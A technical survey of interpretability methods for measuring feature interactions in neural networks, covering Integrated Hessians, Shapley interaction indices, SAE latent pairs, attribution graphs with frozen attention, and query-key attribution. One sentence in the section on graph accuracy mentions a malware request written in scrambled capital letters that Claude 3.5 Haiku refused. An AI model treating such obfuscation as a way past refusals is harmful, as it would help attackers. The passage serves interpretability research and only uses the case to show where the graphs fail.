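The mixed derivative and the finite difference give different results for max(0, a + b − 1), or ReLU(a + b − 1). This function is zero where a + b is below 1 and equals a + b − 1 where it is above 1. The mixed derivative is therefore zero in both regions and undefined on the line between them, whereas the finite difference is 1. A network built only from weighted sums and ReLUs is also piecewise linear, so its second derivatives are zero almost everywhere, and a method that relies on them alone finds no interactions.

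One remedy is to smooth the activation function. The softplus function, (1/β) log(1 + e^(βx)), approaches the ReLU as β grows. With β = 10, the mixed derivative of the smoothed function is 2.5 on the line a + b = 1 but only about 0.0005 at the point (1,1), because the bend is too far away. It therefore helps to integrate the mixed derivative over the whole square between (0,0) and (1,1). The integral exactly equals the finite difference, which is 0.86 for this smoothed function and approaches 1 as β grows. The other remedy is to run the model with both features, with each one alone and with neither, then compute the finite difference from the four outputs, which requires no derivatives.

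### Integrated Hessians

Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020), in *Explaining Explanations*, combined smoothing with integration. They started from Integrated Gradients, a first-order method that moves the input in a straight line from a baseline x′ to the actual input x. Feature i's share, φ_i, is its average derivative along the line times the distance it moved. Since φ_i is itself a function of the input, one can apply the method again to find how much feature j contributed to it. For two different features, the result is

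Γ_ij = (x_i − x_i′)(x_j − x_j′) ∫∫ αβ [∂²f/∂x_i∂x_j at x′ + αβ(x − x′)] dα dβ

where α and β both run from 0 to 1. In words, this is a weighted average of the mixed derivative along the line, times the distances the two features moved. All the entries, including each feature's entry with itself, add up to f(x) − f(x′).

| Function | Mixed derivative at (1,1) | Finite difference | Γ_12 + Γ_21 |
|---|---|---|---|
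| a + b | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ab | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| max(0, a + b − 1), smoothed with very large β | 0 | 1 | 0.35 |

The product equals 1 at (1,1), and neither feature has any effect alone, yet Integrated Hessians splits half of that value between the two features individually. Its entries therefore don't equal the joint effect that an ablation would show. The last two functions also have the same values at all four on/off inputs but get different scores, because the method depends on how each function behaves between those inputs.

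To show why a path is needed, Janizek and colleagues use a network that detects whether exactly one of two features is on. Its output is flat around all four inputs, so the second derivatives there are zero. Integrated Gradients gives both features zero credit at (1,1), just as at (0,0), while Integrated Hessians gives the pair a negative interaction at (1,1).

At each point on the path, computing all pairwise interactions among d features takes about d backward passes, which a GPU can run in parallel. Methods that test pairs separately need on the order of d² forward passes. For a small network with 500 inputs, the researchers estimated that a sampling version of the Shapley interaction index would take 1,000 hours for 1,000 examples. The baseline can be a single reference input, such as all zeros, but a good one is often hard to choose, so they suggest averaging over several training examples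 used as baselines.

They also compared two models on "this movie was not bad". A transformer correctly labelled it positive, with a positive interaction between "not" and "bad". A convolutional network labelled it negative, and its main interactions were negative, such as the one between "movie" and "bad".

### Switching features on and off

*The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal, 2019) treats each feature as either present or absent. A pair's score is its four-term difference, averaged over all orders of adding the features to an empty input. In each order, the background is the set of features added before both members of the pair. A single feature's score is the effect of adding it alone to the empty input, and all the scores add up to the total change in output. For both ab and max(0, a + b − 1), the pair gets the whole value of 1.

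An exact calculation needs the model's output for every subset of features, about a million calls for 20 features. Sampling a few feature orderings takes fewer calls, but scoring every pair with even one ordering of 100 features takes about 5,000. Dhamdhere and colleagues used a first-order method to pick the most important features, then ran the exact calculation on those. An absent word becomes a zero vector or an out-of-vocabulary word, and an absent numerical feature takes its average value. *Faith-Shap* (2022) compares other indices, which average the same differences with different weights.

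The weights matter because a pair's interaction can depend on the rest of the input. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a function that returns 1 if an odd number of its three binary inputs are 1. The paper replaces absent inputs with random values. Two inputs have no interaction if the third is absent, but an interaction of size 1/2 if it is present. Some indices give the pair 0 and others give it 1/4 or −1/4, and neither score shows that all three inputs must act together.

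*SPEX* (2025) describes an algorithm that can handle more than 1,000 inputs without checking every pair. It masks many subsets of the input and assumes that only a few interactions matter, which lets it recover them with techniques from error-correcting codes. It writes the output as a sum of Fourier terms, with one coefficient for each group of inputs. The coefficient for a pair is a quarter of its four-term difference, averaged over all ways of masking the other inputs. The algorithm can fail if many interactions matter, and it takes about 20,000 model calls for 100 inputs.

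*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) cut the number of model calls by about a factor of 10. When a large group of inputs interacts strongly, the researchers noticed, smaller groups within it usually do too. Decision trees learn such patterns well, so they fitted trees to the model's outputs on masked inputs and read the coefficients from the trees. The saving depends on this pattern, and the trees did poorly on simulated functions that lacked it. SPEX and ProxySPEX both replace a masked word with a placeholder token. It is also hard to confirm on real text that the recovered interactions are correct. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) points out that the human annotations in one such test are a flat set of words, whereas SPEX returns combinations.

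### Pairs of SAE latents

All these methods also work for internal features, if "present" and "absent" refer to a latent or an attention head. Few studies have done this so far, and *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) lists as an open challenge how several latents combine or interfere.

Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, ran the largest test on SAE latents. For each prompt, they took the 16 most active latents at one token position, subtracted the decoder contributions of a subset of them from the activation, and measured the output. They did this for 384 of the 65,536 possible subsets. They fitted two models of the output on 256 of these subsets, one with an effect for each latent and one that also had a term for each of the 120 pairs, and tested the predictions on the other 128. The experiments covered three language models with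 4 to 8 billion parameters and six tasks, including subject-verb agreement and recalling facts.

Adding up single effects already predicted the ranking of the subsets well, with an average correlation of 0.978 with the true ranking. Adding pair terms raised the correlation to 0.996. Pair terms helped in all 18 combinations of model and task, and they helped more than the same number of randomly chosen three-way terms. These interactions must come from the later layers.

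The researchers also rotated the 16 contributions into other directions spanning the same space, keeping their total the same. Single effects then explained less of the variance. For subject-verb agreement in Mistral-7B, they left 12% unexplained, compared with 2% for the SAE's latents. This suggests that SAE latents come closer to acting independently than arbitrary directions do, though it doesn't show that they are the best choice.

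Interactions were much larger when the team steered Llama-3.1 8B by adding combinations of 16 published directions while it answered 1,400 exam questions. Single effects left 64% of the variance unexplained, and adding pair terms reduced this to 39%. Steering may produce larger interactions partly because it pushes activations further from their usual values. In the experiments that removed latents, removing only half of each contribution made the effects more additive in eight of nine settings. Ma and colleagues' figures combine the interactions of all the pairs, so they measure how much joint effects matter but not what any pair computes.

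Another approach is to train the dictionary so that its latents interact less. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) describes this for crosscoders, which are dictionaries whose latents each cover several layers. A penalty on interactions made a single dominant latent account for more of the model's performance. The penalty also worsened reconstruction, by a similar amount across Pythia models from 14 million to 1 billion parameters.

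### Attention heads and neurons

Aghilar and colleagues measured interactions between pairs of heads in GPT-2 Small on prompts like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". Earlier work had identified the heads involved and what each one does. The team chose 10 of them and replaced the outputs of every possible subset with average values, giving 1,024 combinations for each of five sets of prompts. They then computed the four-term difference for each pair in 256 contexts, one for each subset of the other eight heads that could be replaced. They call the largest positive value the pair's synergy and the size of the most negative value its redundancy.

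| Pair of heads | Number of pairs | Average synergy | Average redundancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction head and S-inhibition head | 4 | 0.383 | 0.003 |
| Two name-mover heads | 3 | 0.272 | 0.165 |
| Two S-inhibition heads | 6 | 0.200 | 0.039 |
| Duplicate-token head and induction head | 1 | 0.000 | 0.226 |

The first and last rows fit the known circuit. Duplicate-token and induction heads both detect that "John" has already appeared, so either can stand in for the other. S-inhibition heads use that information to turn attention away from "John", so they depend on the induction heads. The paper describes pairs of heads with the same job as mostly redundant, but its averages show more synergy than redundancy for both kinds of pair. Because a score is the largest value out of 256 contexts, one unusual combination of ablated heads can determine it.

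Butler and colleagues studied Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on multiple-choice history questions, treating the 96 heads in each group of three neighbouring layers as features. They set random subsets of these heads to zero 5,000 times and measured accuracy on 120 questions, which took about two and a half hours per group. Ablating each of the 4,560 pairs jointly would have taken almost as long and tested each pair in only one context. The model kept more of its accuracy on new questions when they chose which heads to remove using ProxySPEX rather than single-head effects. Interactions made up a larger share of the effects in later layers, especially interactions between heads in the same layer.

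Heads in the same layer do not read each other's output, so their interactions must arise in later computation. Only the last layer's MLP and the final steps follow that layer's attention heads. Some of the increase may therefore come from using accuracy as the output. An answer switches from wrong to right when the combined evidence crosses a threshold, which creates interactions even if the heads simply add to the logits.

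### Opposite meanings of "redundant"

*Empirical Margin Sensitivity* (2026) ablated attention heads and selected MLP neurons in medical language models, first separately and then together. In AlphaMed-8B, the two separate effects added up to about 7.6, but the joint effect was 1.8 smaller, which the paper calls redundancy. In the other models, the joint effect differed from the sum by at most 0.36. The researchers did not interpret these differences because they had not replicated them.

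Comparing AND with OR shows why this label is doubtful. Suppose both components start on, and damage is the drop in output.

| Function | Damage from removing a | From removing b | From removing both | Joint damage minus the sum | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a AND b | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| a OR b | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

If the output needs both components (an AND), the joint effect of removing them is smaller than the sum of their separate effects. The same shortfall would also appear if the neurons process what the heads write, since removing either one breaks the same chain. With two true backups (an OR), removing either does little damage and removing both does a lot, so the joint effect is larger than the sum. Aghilar and colleagues call this OR pattern "redundancy", so the word has opposite meanings in the two papers. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) describes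 the same shortfall for induction heads and the larger group of heads around them and interprets it as overlap, though a chain could also explain it.

Some researchers also use "synergy" for a statistical quantity. *A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* (2026) approximates the interaction between two heads by their mutual information, which measures how well one head's activity predicts the other's. In the first layer of BERT, nearly every pair had the same score, about 6.2. In this report's terms, mutual information is closer to co-occurrence, because it is measured without changing either head.

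### Obstacles to measuring pairs inside a network

The number of feature pairs grows with the square of the number of features. The GPT-4 dictionary with 16 million latents has about 128 trillion pairs. A single token with 64 active latents has only 2,016, but testing them all for one output still takes one joint ablation per pair, and the results hold only for that token.

Gradients take less compute. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) corrects first-order estimates with second derivatives, using one extra backward pass, and tests this on models with up to 9 billion parameters. One pass gives the sum of each feature's interactions with everything else that changed. Separating all the pairs among 64 latents takes about 64 passes, far fewer than the 2,016 pairs. However, derivatives only describe small changes. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) found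 that first-order estimates were close for small steering steps. When steps were five times the size scaled to the latent's highest observed activation, most estimates were wrong by more than half their own size. Second derivatives extend the range but can still miss a threshold, as they did for max(0, a + b − 1).

Ablations can put the network in states that never occur on real text, and removing two features at once is probably worse in this respect than removing one. Random masking of 96 heads removes about 48 of them on average, so some of the interactions that Butler and colleagues found may exist only in a badly damaged model.

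Other components can also compensate for the one removed. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) reports that, on ordinary text, other components partly compensated for the removal of many later-layer heads in Pythia-1B. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) instead attributes part of the effect to heads that already counteract the component in the intact model and do so less once it is removed. In either case, the effect of removing one component includes how other components respond, so a pair's score can depend on a third component that was not ablated.

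SAEs add a complication because a concept may be split over several latents. *Many Are My Names* (2026) gives this as a reason to prefer steering to ablation, since the other latents still represent the concept after one is removed. Transcoders can also leave out part of the computation. For some prompts, Deng and colleagues could ablate essentially all of the most active transcoder latents without changing Gemma's answer. They suspect the transcoder's error term carried the missing information. No pair of latents would have had a measurable joint effect on the answer for those prompts.

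### Joint effects without roles

A joint effect has no direction, even when it is measured perfectly. Exchanging a and b in the four-term difference swaps its two middle terms and leaves the value unchanged. Γ_ij equals Γ_ji because the order of differentiation doesn't matter, and *Higher-Order Feature Attribution* (2025) describes this symmetry as a general property of second-order attributions. The pair (dog, cat) therefore has the same score as (cat, dog), as it does in a bilinear layer.

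The interaction score for "dog" and "cat" may change between "the dog chased the cat" and "the cat chased the dog", because the network is processing a different input. If the output is the logit of "cat" as the answer to "Who ran away?", the score might be positive for one sentence and negative for the other. That would show that the answer depends on the animals' order, but the score alone wouldn't be enough to tell which one did the chasing.

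Taking the features from different token positions adds some of the missing information. A researcher can ablate the "dog" latent at the second word and the "cat" latent at the fifth, and score that pair separately from "cat" at the second and "dog" at the fifth. Ma and colleagues took all 16 latents from one position, so their pairs could distinguish roles only if the latents themselves were role-specific. Aghilar and colleagues' heads have different jobs in the circuit, such as copying a name, but a head can copy the name of any person in the prompt.

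A word's position does not determine its role, since a passive sentence puts the patient first. To connect a joint effect to roles, one would have to show that it follows the agent from the start of an active sentence to the end of the passive version. "Who did what to whom" also involves three items: the agent, the verb and the patient. If the answer needs all three together, the score for any two can drop to zero when the third is absent.

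## Edges in attribution graphs when attention is frozen

A joint-effect score measures how much a pair of latents matters to an output, but doesn't show the steps in between. An attribution graph traces those steps for one prompt, from the input tokens through the active latents to the next word. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) builds such graphs for two Anthropic models, an 18-layer research model and Claude 3.5 Haiku. It holds the models' attention patterns fixed to make the edges exact, so the graphs omit the computation that determines which earlier tokens the model attends to.

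### Building a graph for one prompt

The team first trains a cross-layer transcoder. Each latent reads the residual stream at one layer and has a separate decoder vector for the MLP at that layer and at every later one. If x^l is the residual stream at layer l, the latents' activations and the predicted MLP output are

a^l = JumpReLU(W_enc^l x^l)

ŷ^l = W_dec^(1→l) a^1 + W_dec^(2→l) a^2 + … + W_dec^(l→l) a^l

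A JumpReLU returns its input if it is above a threshold and zero otherwise. The largest transcoder for the research model had 10 million latents, of which about 88 were active per token. The largest for Haiku had 30 million, with about 235 active.

Replacing all the MLPs with the transcoder gives a replacement model, in which attention works as usual. For the research model, it predicted the same next token as the original on about 50% of test prompts, which were chosen so that the original completes them correctly but with less than 80% confidence. Small errors in early layers grow as later layers process them, so the researchers build a more exact local replacement model for each prompt they study. At every layer and position, it adds back the difference between the MLP's true output and the transcoder's. It also fixes the attention patterns and normalisation scaling factors at their values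 from the original run.

The local replacement model reproduces the original model's activations and output exactly, by construction. This doesn't show that the transcoder is accurate, because even a useless transcoder would match exactly once the parts it failed to reproduce were added back.

The graph has nodes for the input tokens, the active latents, the error terms and the most likely next tokens. Since attention and normalisation are fixed, everything between one latent's output and another's input is linear, and the edge from source s to target t is

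A(s→t) = a_s × w(s→t)

The edge from source s to target t is a_s w(s→t), where a_s is the source's activation and w(s→t) is the sum over all linear routes from the source's decoder vectors to the target's encoder vector. A route can stay in the residual stream, which leaves the vector unchanged, or pass through attention heads, each of which multiplies the vector by pattern(q, k) W_O W_V. Suppose a "cat" latent has activation 2, one head gives its position a weight of 0.4, and the head's output-value matrix turns each unit of "cat" into 1.5 units of input to a latent that promotes the word "cat". The edge is 2 × 0.4 × 1.5 = 1.2. With an attention weight of 0.2, it would be 0.6.

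The edges into a latent, plus a constant, add up to the value that its JumpReLU compares with the threshold. One backward pass from a target node gives all its incoming edges. No edges lead into error nodes, so tracing stops there.

### Pruning

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. To find the important ones, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge and rescale each node's incoming edges to add up to one. The influence of one node on another is the sum over all paths between them, where each path counts as the product of its edges. If an output takes 0.25 of its input from A and 0.75 from B, and B takes 0.4 of its input from A, then A's influence on the output is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.55. If A is the table of rescaled edges, the influences are

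B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)^(−1) − I

By default, the researchers keep the nodes responsible for 80% of the influence on the output, and then the edges responsible for 98% of what remains. This cuts the number of nodes about tenfold and the number of edges about 500-fold. For a prompt asking for the acronym of an invented organisation, the default left 55 nodes, while a threshold of 95% left 236. A pruned graph can still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, so they group similar latents by hand into "supernodes".

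### How closely the graphs match the model

Ameisen and colleagues measure how much of a graph rests on error nodes. The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that comes from input tokens rather than error nodes. The completeness score gives partial credit by measuring how much of the input to each important node comes from nodes other than errors. For a prompt that ends in "telephone", the cross-layer transcoder scored 0.61 on replacement and 0.80 on completeness, while ordinary transcoders, trained separately for each layer, scored 0.37 and 0.78. Graphs for some prompts are much worse. When a user asked Haiku for malware in scrambled capital letters, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph could not show why Haiku refused.

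A cross-layer transcoder makes graphs simpler partly by skipping steps. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer graph contained a chain of seven Copenhagen latents, each activating the next. The cross-layer graph replaced the chain with latents in layer 1. The per-layer graph also had Copenhagen and Denmark latents that reinforced one another, and the cross-layer graph omits this reinforcement. If the original model works as the per-layer graph shows, the cross-layer graph misrepresents its mechanism.

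The main check on this is to change a latent's activation in the original model and compare the result with the graph's prediction. Over 20 prompts, the team removed each latent in turn and recorded the effect on downstream latents. The size of these effects had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence calculated from the graph. The team also compared how the local replacement model and the original responded to the same disturbance. One layer later, the changes in the two models pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies grew substantially over further layers.

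The interventions are a weaker test than they appear. With attention fixed, a direct edge describes a linear effect of one latent's decoder on another's encoder, so an experiment will almost certainly confirm it. Ameisen and colleagues point this out and say the real test is whether the effects carry on to later latents and the output. They often had to set latents to negative multiples of their original activation to change the output, and they reported results for the layer range with the largest effect.

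*Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism*, by the interpretability company Goodfire, studied a mechanism that earlier work had already explained in GPT-2. It concludes that the method can find real structure but may break a computation into different parts than the network does. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that a graph primarily explains the substitute model, but grants that interventions on the original are partly independent of the substitute. In a companion study, Anthropic's researchers asked Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas and found a path through latents for Texas. When they replaced these with latents for California, Haiku itself answered "Sacramento".

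### Edges for one prompt and weights for all prompts

Edges are specific to one prompt because they depend on the source's activation a_s and the attention patterns. But when the source and target are at the same position, the route through the residual stream has a virtual weight that is the same on every prompt. This weight is the inner product of the target's encoder vector with the sum of the source's decoder vectors for the layers in between. Multiplying it by a_s gives that route's contribution on a given prompt.

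Virtual weights have the same weakness as the pair tables of bilinear layers: many of them never matter. In a sample of about 150 million tokens, even some of the largest positive weights connected latents that were never active together. The team therefore reweights each virtual weight V_ij from latent i to latent j by how the two activate in real text:

V_ij × E[a_i a_j] / E[a_j]

This made the strongest connections of a latent that promotes names of games much easier to interpret. But the ranking now depends heavily on co-occurrence, and some connections with tiny virtual weights rank near the top. The formula also misses inhibition when one latent reliably stops another from activating, because the two never occur together and their connection gets a weight of zero.

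It worked better to look only at latents active on at least 10 of the 10,000 problems of adding two numbers below 100. Most connections between these latents made sense given the numbers that activate each one. However, these weights only describe connections within one token position. Any link between a latent at "dog" and a latent at a later word passes through attention, so its strength varies with the attention pattern.

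### AND, OR and the threshold

Each edge is one source's contribution to the target's summed input, so no edge represents the joint effect of two sources. Sources can interact only at the target's threshold, the one nonlinearity left in the local replacement model. The table shows the activation of a target with a threshold of 1 and only two inputs.

| Edges from a and b | Neither on | Only a on | Only b on | Both on | Interaction |
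|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 1.2 and 1.2 | 0 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 0 |
| 1.2 and 0.6 | 0 | 1.2 | 0 | 1.8 | 0.6 |

The graph in every row has two arrows into one node. With edges of 0.6, the target is active only when both sources are (AND). With edges of 1.2, either source is enough (OR). The interaction in the OR row is zero because a JumpReLU passes the sum on unchanged once it is above the threshold. If the output is instead whether the target is active (1 or 0), the interaction is −1.

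Telling these cases apart requires comparing the sizes of the edges with the threshold and accounting for the target's other inputs. A third edge of 0.5 turns the AND into an OR, because one input is then enough to exceed the threshold (0.6 + 0.5 > 1). An inhibitory edge of −0.5 turns the OR into an AND, because one input is no longer enough (1.2 − 0.5 < 1). Pruning removes most of a graph's edges, and many small ones together could also turn an AND into an OR or the reverse.

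Adding inputs before a threshold also limits what one latent can detect. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a latent for "the sum is 5". Before the threshold, its inputs for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 add up to the same total as its inputs for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, because each total includes all four digits once. If the latent is active for both correct pairs, it must also be active for at least one wrong pair. A network therefore needs an intermediate step. In Haiku's graph for 36 + 59, the latents for this step resemble entries in a lookup table. One group is active if one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and it feeds latents for sums ending in 5. When the researchers suppressed the latents for a number ending in 6, Haiku answered 98 instead of 95.

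The same limit applies to relations. If a layer receives a city and a country as separate inputs, a latent that is active for (Paris, France) and (Rome, Italy) must also be active for (Paris, Italy) or (Rome, France). To check whether a capital fits its country, the transcoder needs latents for narrower combinations and a later latent that collects them. The graph would show each narrower combination as its own node, which is easier to find than an AND represented only by the sizes of two edges.

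### What happens when two animals exchange roles

Suppose a model reads "The dog chased the cat. The animal that ran away was the" and answers "cat". One attention head at the last word finds the animal that was chased and copies its name. If each animal's latent has activation 1, and each unit of activation that the head copies adds 1 to the latent that promotes that animal's name, then each edge equals the head's attention weight on that animal. The weights below are invented.

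| First sentence | Weight on "dog" | Weight on "cat" | Strongest edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| The dog chased the cat | 0.1 | 0.8 | "cat" at word 5 to "say cat" |
| The cat chased the dog | 0.8 | 0.1 | "dog" at word 5 to "say dog" |
| The cat was chased by the dog | 0.1 | 0.8 | "cat" at word 2 to "say cat" |

The three graphs differ in the right way. The strongest edge follows the patient when the animals exchange roles, and again when the passive sentence moves it to the front. However, the weights in the middle columns went into the graphs as measured constants. The argument that such graphs do not explain the binding has four steps:

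1. Only attention moves information between positions, and the match between queries and keys determines the attention pattern.
2. An attribution graph copies the pattern from the original run, so a latent's effect on a query or a key produces no edge.
3. Exchanging the roles changes the scores and the pattern, and thereby the edges.
4. The graphs for the two sentences therefore differ, but no node or edge in either one accounts for the change in the pattern.

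The graph shows which position the head read, which is an outcome of binding, but not why the head read it. If a latent marks the cat as the one chased and so makes the head read the cat's position, the graph has no edge for that effect. Pruning removes the latent if it has no other influence on the answer. Something similar may have happened with the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the research model completes with "DAG". The word "National" has almost no influence in the graph, and Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it acts mainly on attention patterns.

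Whether exchanging roles changes the attention pattern (the third step) depends on the model. Attention from the last word might read the same position in both sentences, with a different role-specific latent active there in each, such as "cat as patient". The graph would then contain the role as a node. But this latent would need information about the verb, and perhaps about the other animal, that attention had brought from other positions, so we would again have to explain, at an earlier layer, why a head read those positions. If that head always reads the previous word, the explanation is simple and freezing the pattern loses little.

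Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. They say they focused on cases where attention isn't central, and found many others in which the limitation makes the graphs "essentially useless". In one, Haiku reads "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" and predicts "Sally". The graph links the earlier "Sally" directly to the prediction, but doesn't show that Haiku read that word because it came after "Aunt". In another, a multiple-choice question asks when World War II ended. The graph shows that Haiku answered "B" because it read from the position of option B, but doesn't show how it knew that 1945 was correct.

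Kamath and colleagues, who later extended the graphs to cover attention scores, point out that the original graphs also don't show which heads carried the information. Each edge sums the contributions of all the heads that could have carried it. When two latents are several layers apart, the sum also includes chains of heads, and the number of possible chains grows exponentially with the distance. Two prompts could therefore have similar edges even if entirely different heads carried the information.

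### Why frozen graphs can still support interventions

The defence of freezing attention is that what a model does with a given attention pattern can be studied separately from why it has that pattern. An answer to the first question can be correct without an answer to the second. For "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the research model's graph has one path from "sport" that promotes several sports and another from "Michael Jordan" that promotes basketball. Suppressing the latents at the start of either path greatly changed the output but had much less effect on the other path, as the graph predicts. This finding about the model is valid, but both paths could simply add to the logits, like the country and capital groups that Deng and colleagues found.

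In the dog and cat example, suppressing "cat" at word 5 should make the answer "cat" less likely, which would confirm that the answer came from that word. But Ameisen and colleagues also hold attention patterns at their original values while they intervene, so suppressing a latent that marks the cat as the patient could not make the head attend to "dog" instead, even if it would in the freely running model. These interventions can confirm the path that information took, but they cannot test why the head attended to a particular word.

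Testing what determines where a head attends requires letting the attention pattern change. *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (2026) does this for language models that track which object is in which box. The experiments change a binding ID, an internal label that links an object to its box, and measure how far a head's attention shifts from tokens with the original label to tokens with the new one. They also measure how often the most-attended label switches.

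### Open-source tools and methods that skip the transcoder

Researchers outside Anthropic can build attribution graphs for open models with the open-source library *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025). It computes the graph for a prompt, prunes it, displays it and runs interventions. The graph starts from the ten most likely next tokens, or from fewer if those cover 95% of the probability. The library works on models with up to 14 billion parameters, up from 2 billion for earlier open-source tools. People without their own hardware can use it through the website Neuronpedia. Hanna and colleagues warn that the graphs often miss latents relevant to attention, because the edges treat the attention pattern as fixed.

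Two later applications also hold attention patterns fixed. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies the method to a version of Google's Gemma 3 that accepts images, and *DifFRACT* (2026) applies it to diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* also limits each graph to the 7,500 most influential latents, since larger graphs fit poorly in memory.

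Training the transcoders takes a lot of compute. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that a cross-layer transcoder with 2 million latents for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 takes about 210 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip, and one with 5 million latents for the 9-billion-parameter version takes about 3,800 hours. Several newer methods avoid this training, but they don't all explain the attention patterns. *ADAG* (2026) builds graphs from the model's own MLP neurons, then groups and labels them automatically. It doesn't trace attribution back through queries and keys, so its graphs also leave the attention patterns unexplained. *Attention as a Routing Graph* (2026) takes the attention patterns from a single run, works backward from the answer to a small set of links, and tests whether removing them does more damage than removing random links. This method takes little compute and shows which positions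 the model attended to, but it also takes the attention patterns as given.

*Every Component is a Lookup* (Chen, van Stein and Plaat, 2026) goes further by tracing credit through queries, keys and values. Its method, UNPACK, treats attention and MLPs as lookups in which scores select among stored values. Each score is a sum of contributions from earlier components, so the method can divide credit among those components and repeat the step until it reaches the input tokens. It needs one run of the model and no training.

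UNPACK was tested on GPT-2 Small with 100 prompts like the Mary and John sentence from Aghilar and colleagues' study of attention heads. The correct name received the most credit on 97% of prompts when UNPACK traced credit through all three inputs, compared with 21% when it traced only the keys. For the wrong answer, "John", the first "John" received about 22% of the positive credit and the second 7%. This fits the known circuit, which the second mention triggers. UNPACK also identified the S-inhibition heads as the strongest influence on the name-mover heads' queries, a connection that frozen graphs would omit. The difference between the two mentions also appeared in five Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters.

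However, this is one task with a known answer, and the method does not predict the effect of changing the input. Its rankings recovered the circuit only after the researchers had chosen whether to look at queries, keys or values, and someone studying an unknown circuit would not know which to choose. The method also splits credit equally among the three by convention, rather than measuring each one's share. Because its units are whole heads and MLPs, it could show that one head changed another's query, but not whether that query selected for a name, a role or a position.

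Other researchers change the attention layers. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes further training that makes most of a model's attention weights exactly zero. In ten graphs, the sparse model needed 16.1 times fewer pairs of query and key positions than the original GPT-2 to account for 90% of the attribution. This reduction made it possible to calculate how the graph's other features affected each pair's query and key. These graphs describe the retrained model, which may attend to different words than the original, or for different reasons. Neuronpedia (2026) has also added graphs from the OpenMOSS research group that replace attention with trained sparse units and trace queries and keys.

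UNPACK divides an attention score among the components that wrote to the key position while holding the query fixed. But the score is a product of the query and the key, so a "patient" feature at the key may raise it only if the query contains a feature that matches it. A list of contributions to the key, or to the query, does not show which key feature matched which query feature.

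## Attention scores as sums over pairs of query and key features

An attention score is the product of a query and a key, and an SAE can break the residual stream vectors that produce them into sums of latents. Multiplying out the two sums gives one term for each pair of latents, one at the query position and one at the key position. Kamath and colleagues call this list of terms a query-key (QK) attribution and use it to explain the attention patterns that Ameisen and colleagues had treated as constants in their attribution graphs.

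### Multiplying out the score

Suppose researchers have an SAE for the residual stream at the layer where a head reads. The vectors at the query and key positions are then

x_q = a_1 v_1 + … + a_n v_n + c + e_q

x_k = b_1 v_1 + … + b_n v_n + c + e_k

where a_i and b_j are the activations of the latents at the two positions, the v's are the decoder directions, c is the decoder's bias, and the e's are the parts that the SAE fails to reconstruct. Substituting both into the score gives

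score(q, k) = Σ_i Σ_j a_i b_j (v_i^T W_QK v_j) + (all terms that contain c, e_q or e_k)

The equation is exact because the score is bilinear. With 50 active latents at each position, it has 2,500 terms for pairs of latents and 204 that involve a bias or an error. The factor in brackets depends only on the model's weights, and the activations come from the prompt. If one latent on each side goes from 0 to 1, the interaction in the score is exactly v_i^T W_QK v_j, whatever else is active.

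Claude 3.5 Haiku continues the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Mary Sue. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt Mary" with "Sue". In this example, the query position is the last "Mary" and the key position is "Sue". The example assumes two active latents at each position and uses invented values for the terms.

| Query latent | Key latent: "word after Mary" | Key latent: "name of an aunt or uncle" |
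|---|---|---|
| "Mary" | 3 | 0 |
| "name of an aunt or uncle" | 0 | 2 |

The score is 3 + 0 + 0 + 2 = 5. Suppose the text also mentions an Aunt Rose. "Rose" is an aunt's name but does not follow "Mary", so its score is 2. If these are the only two positions and the scores are already scaled, the softmax gives "Sue" a weight of e^5/(e^5 + e^2), or about 0.95.

The aunt-or-uncle pair supplies 2 of the 5 points in the score for "Sue", but it doesn't affect the relative weights of "Sue" and "Rose", because both positions receive it. Subtracting 2 from both scores leaves the weight on "Sue" at 0.95, while subtracting the other 3 points from "Sue" lowers it to 0.5. The pair only helps separate the two names from words that aren't names of relatives. So the largest terms in a score may not explain why the head attends more to one position than another.

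The weights on pairs of query and key features depend on order, unlike the pair weights of a bilinear layer, because the query and key vectors come from different positions and the antisymmetric part of W_QK does not cancel out. If W_QK has rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0), a query vector (1, 0) and a key vector (0, 1) give a score of 1, and exchanging them gives −1. The weight for "dog" as query and "cat" as key can differ from the weight for the reverse, but this order distinguishes query from key, not agent from patient.

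Normalisation and rotary position embeddings (RoPE) complicate the formula in real models. If the model normalises the vectors first, one has to fix the scaling factor and apply it to every latent's direction. RoPE, which many models use, rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on their position. The score then contains positional information that is absent from the residual stream, and the weight for a pair of latents changes with the distance between the words. Kamath and colleagues expect the expansion to carry over to such models. *Handling Bias and RoPE in QK Attention with a Unified Geometric View* proposes keeping one fixed bilinear core for heads with these extra terms.

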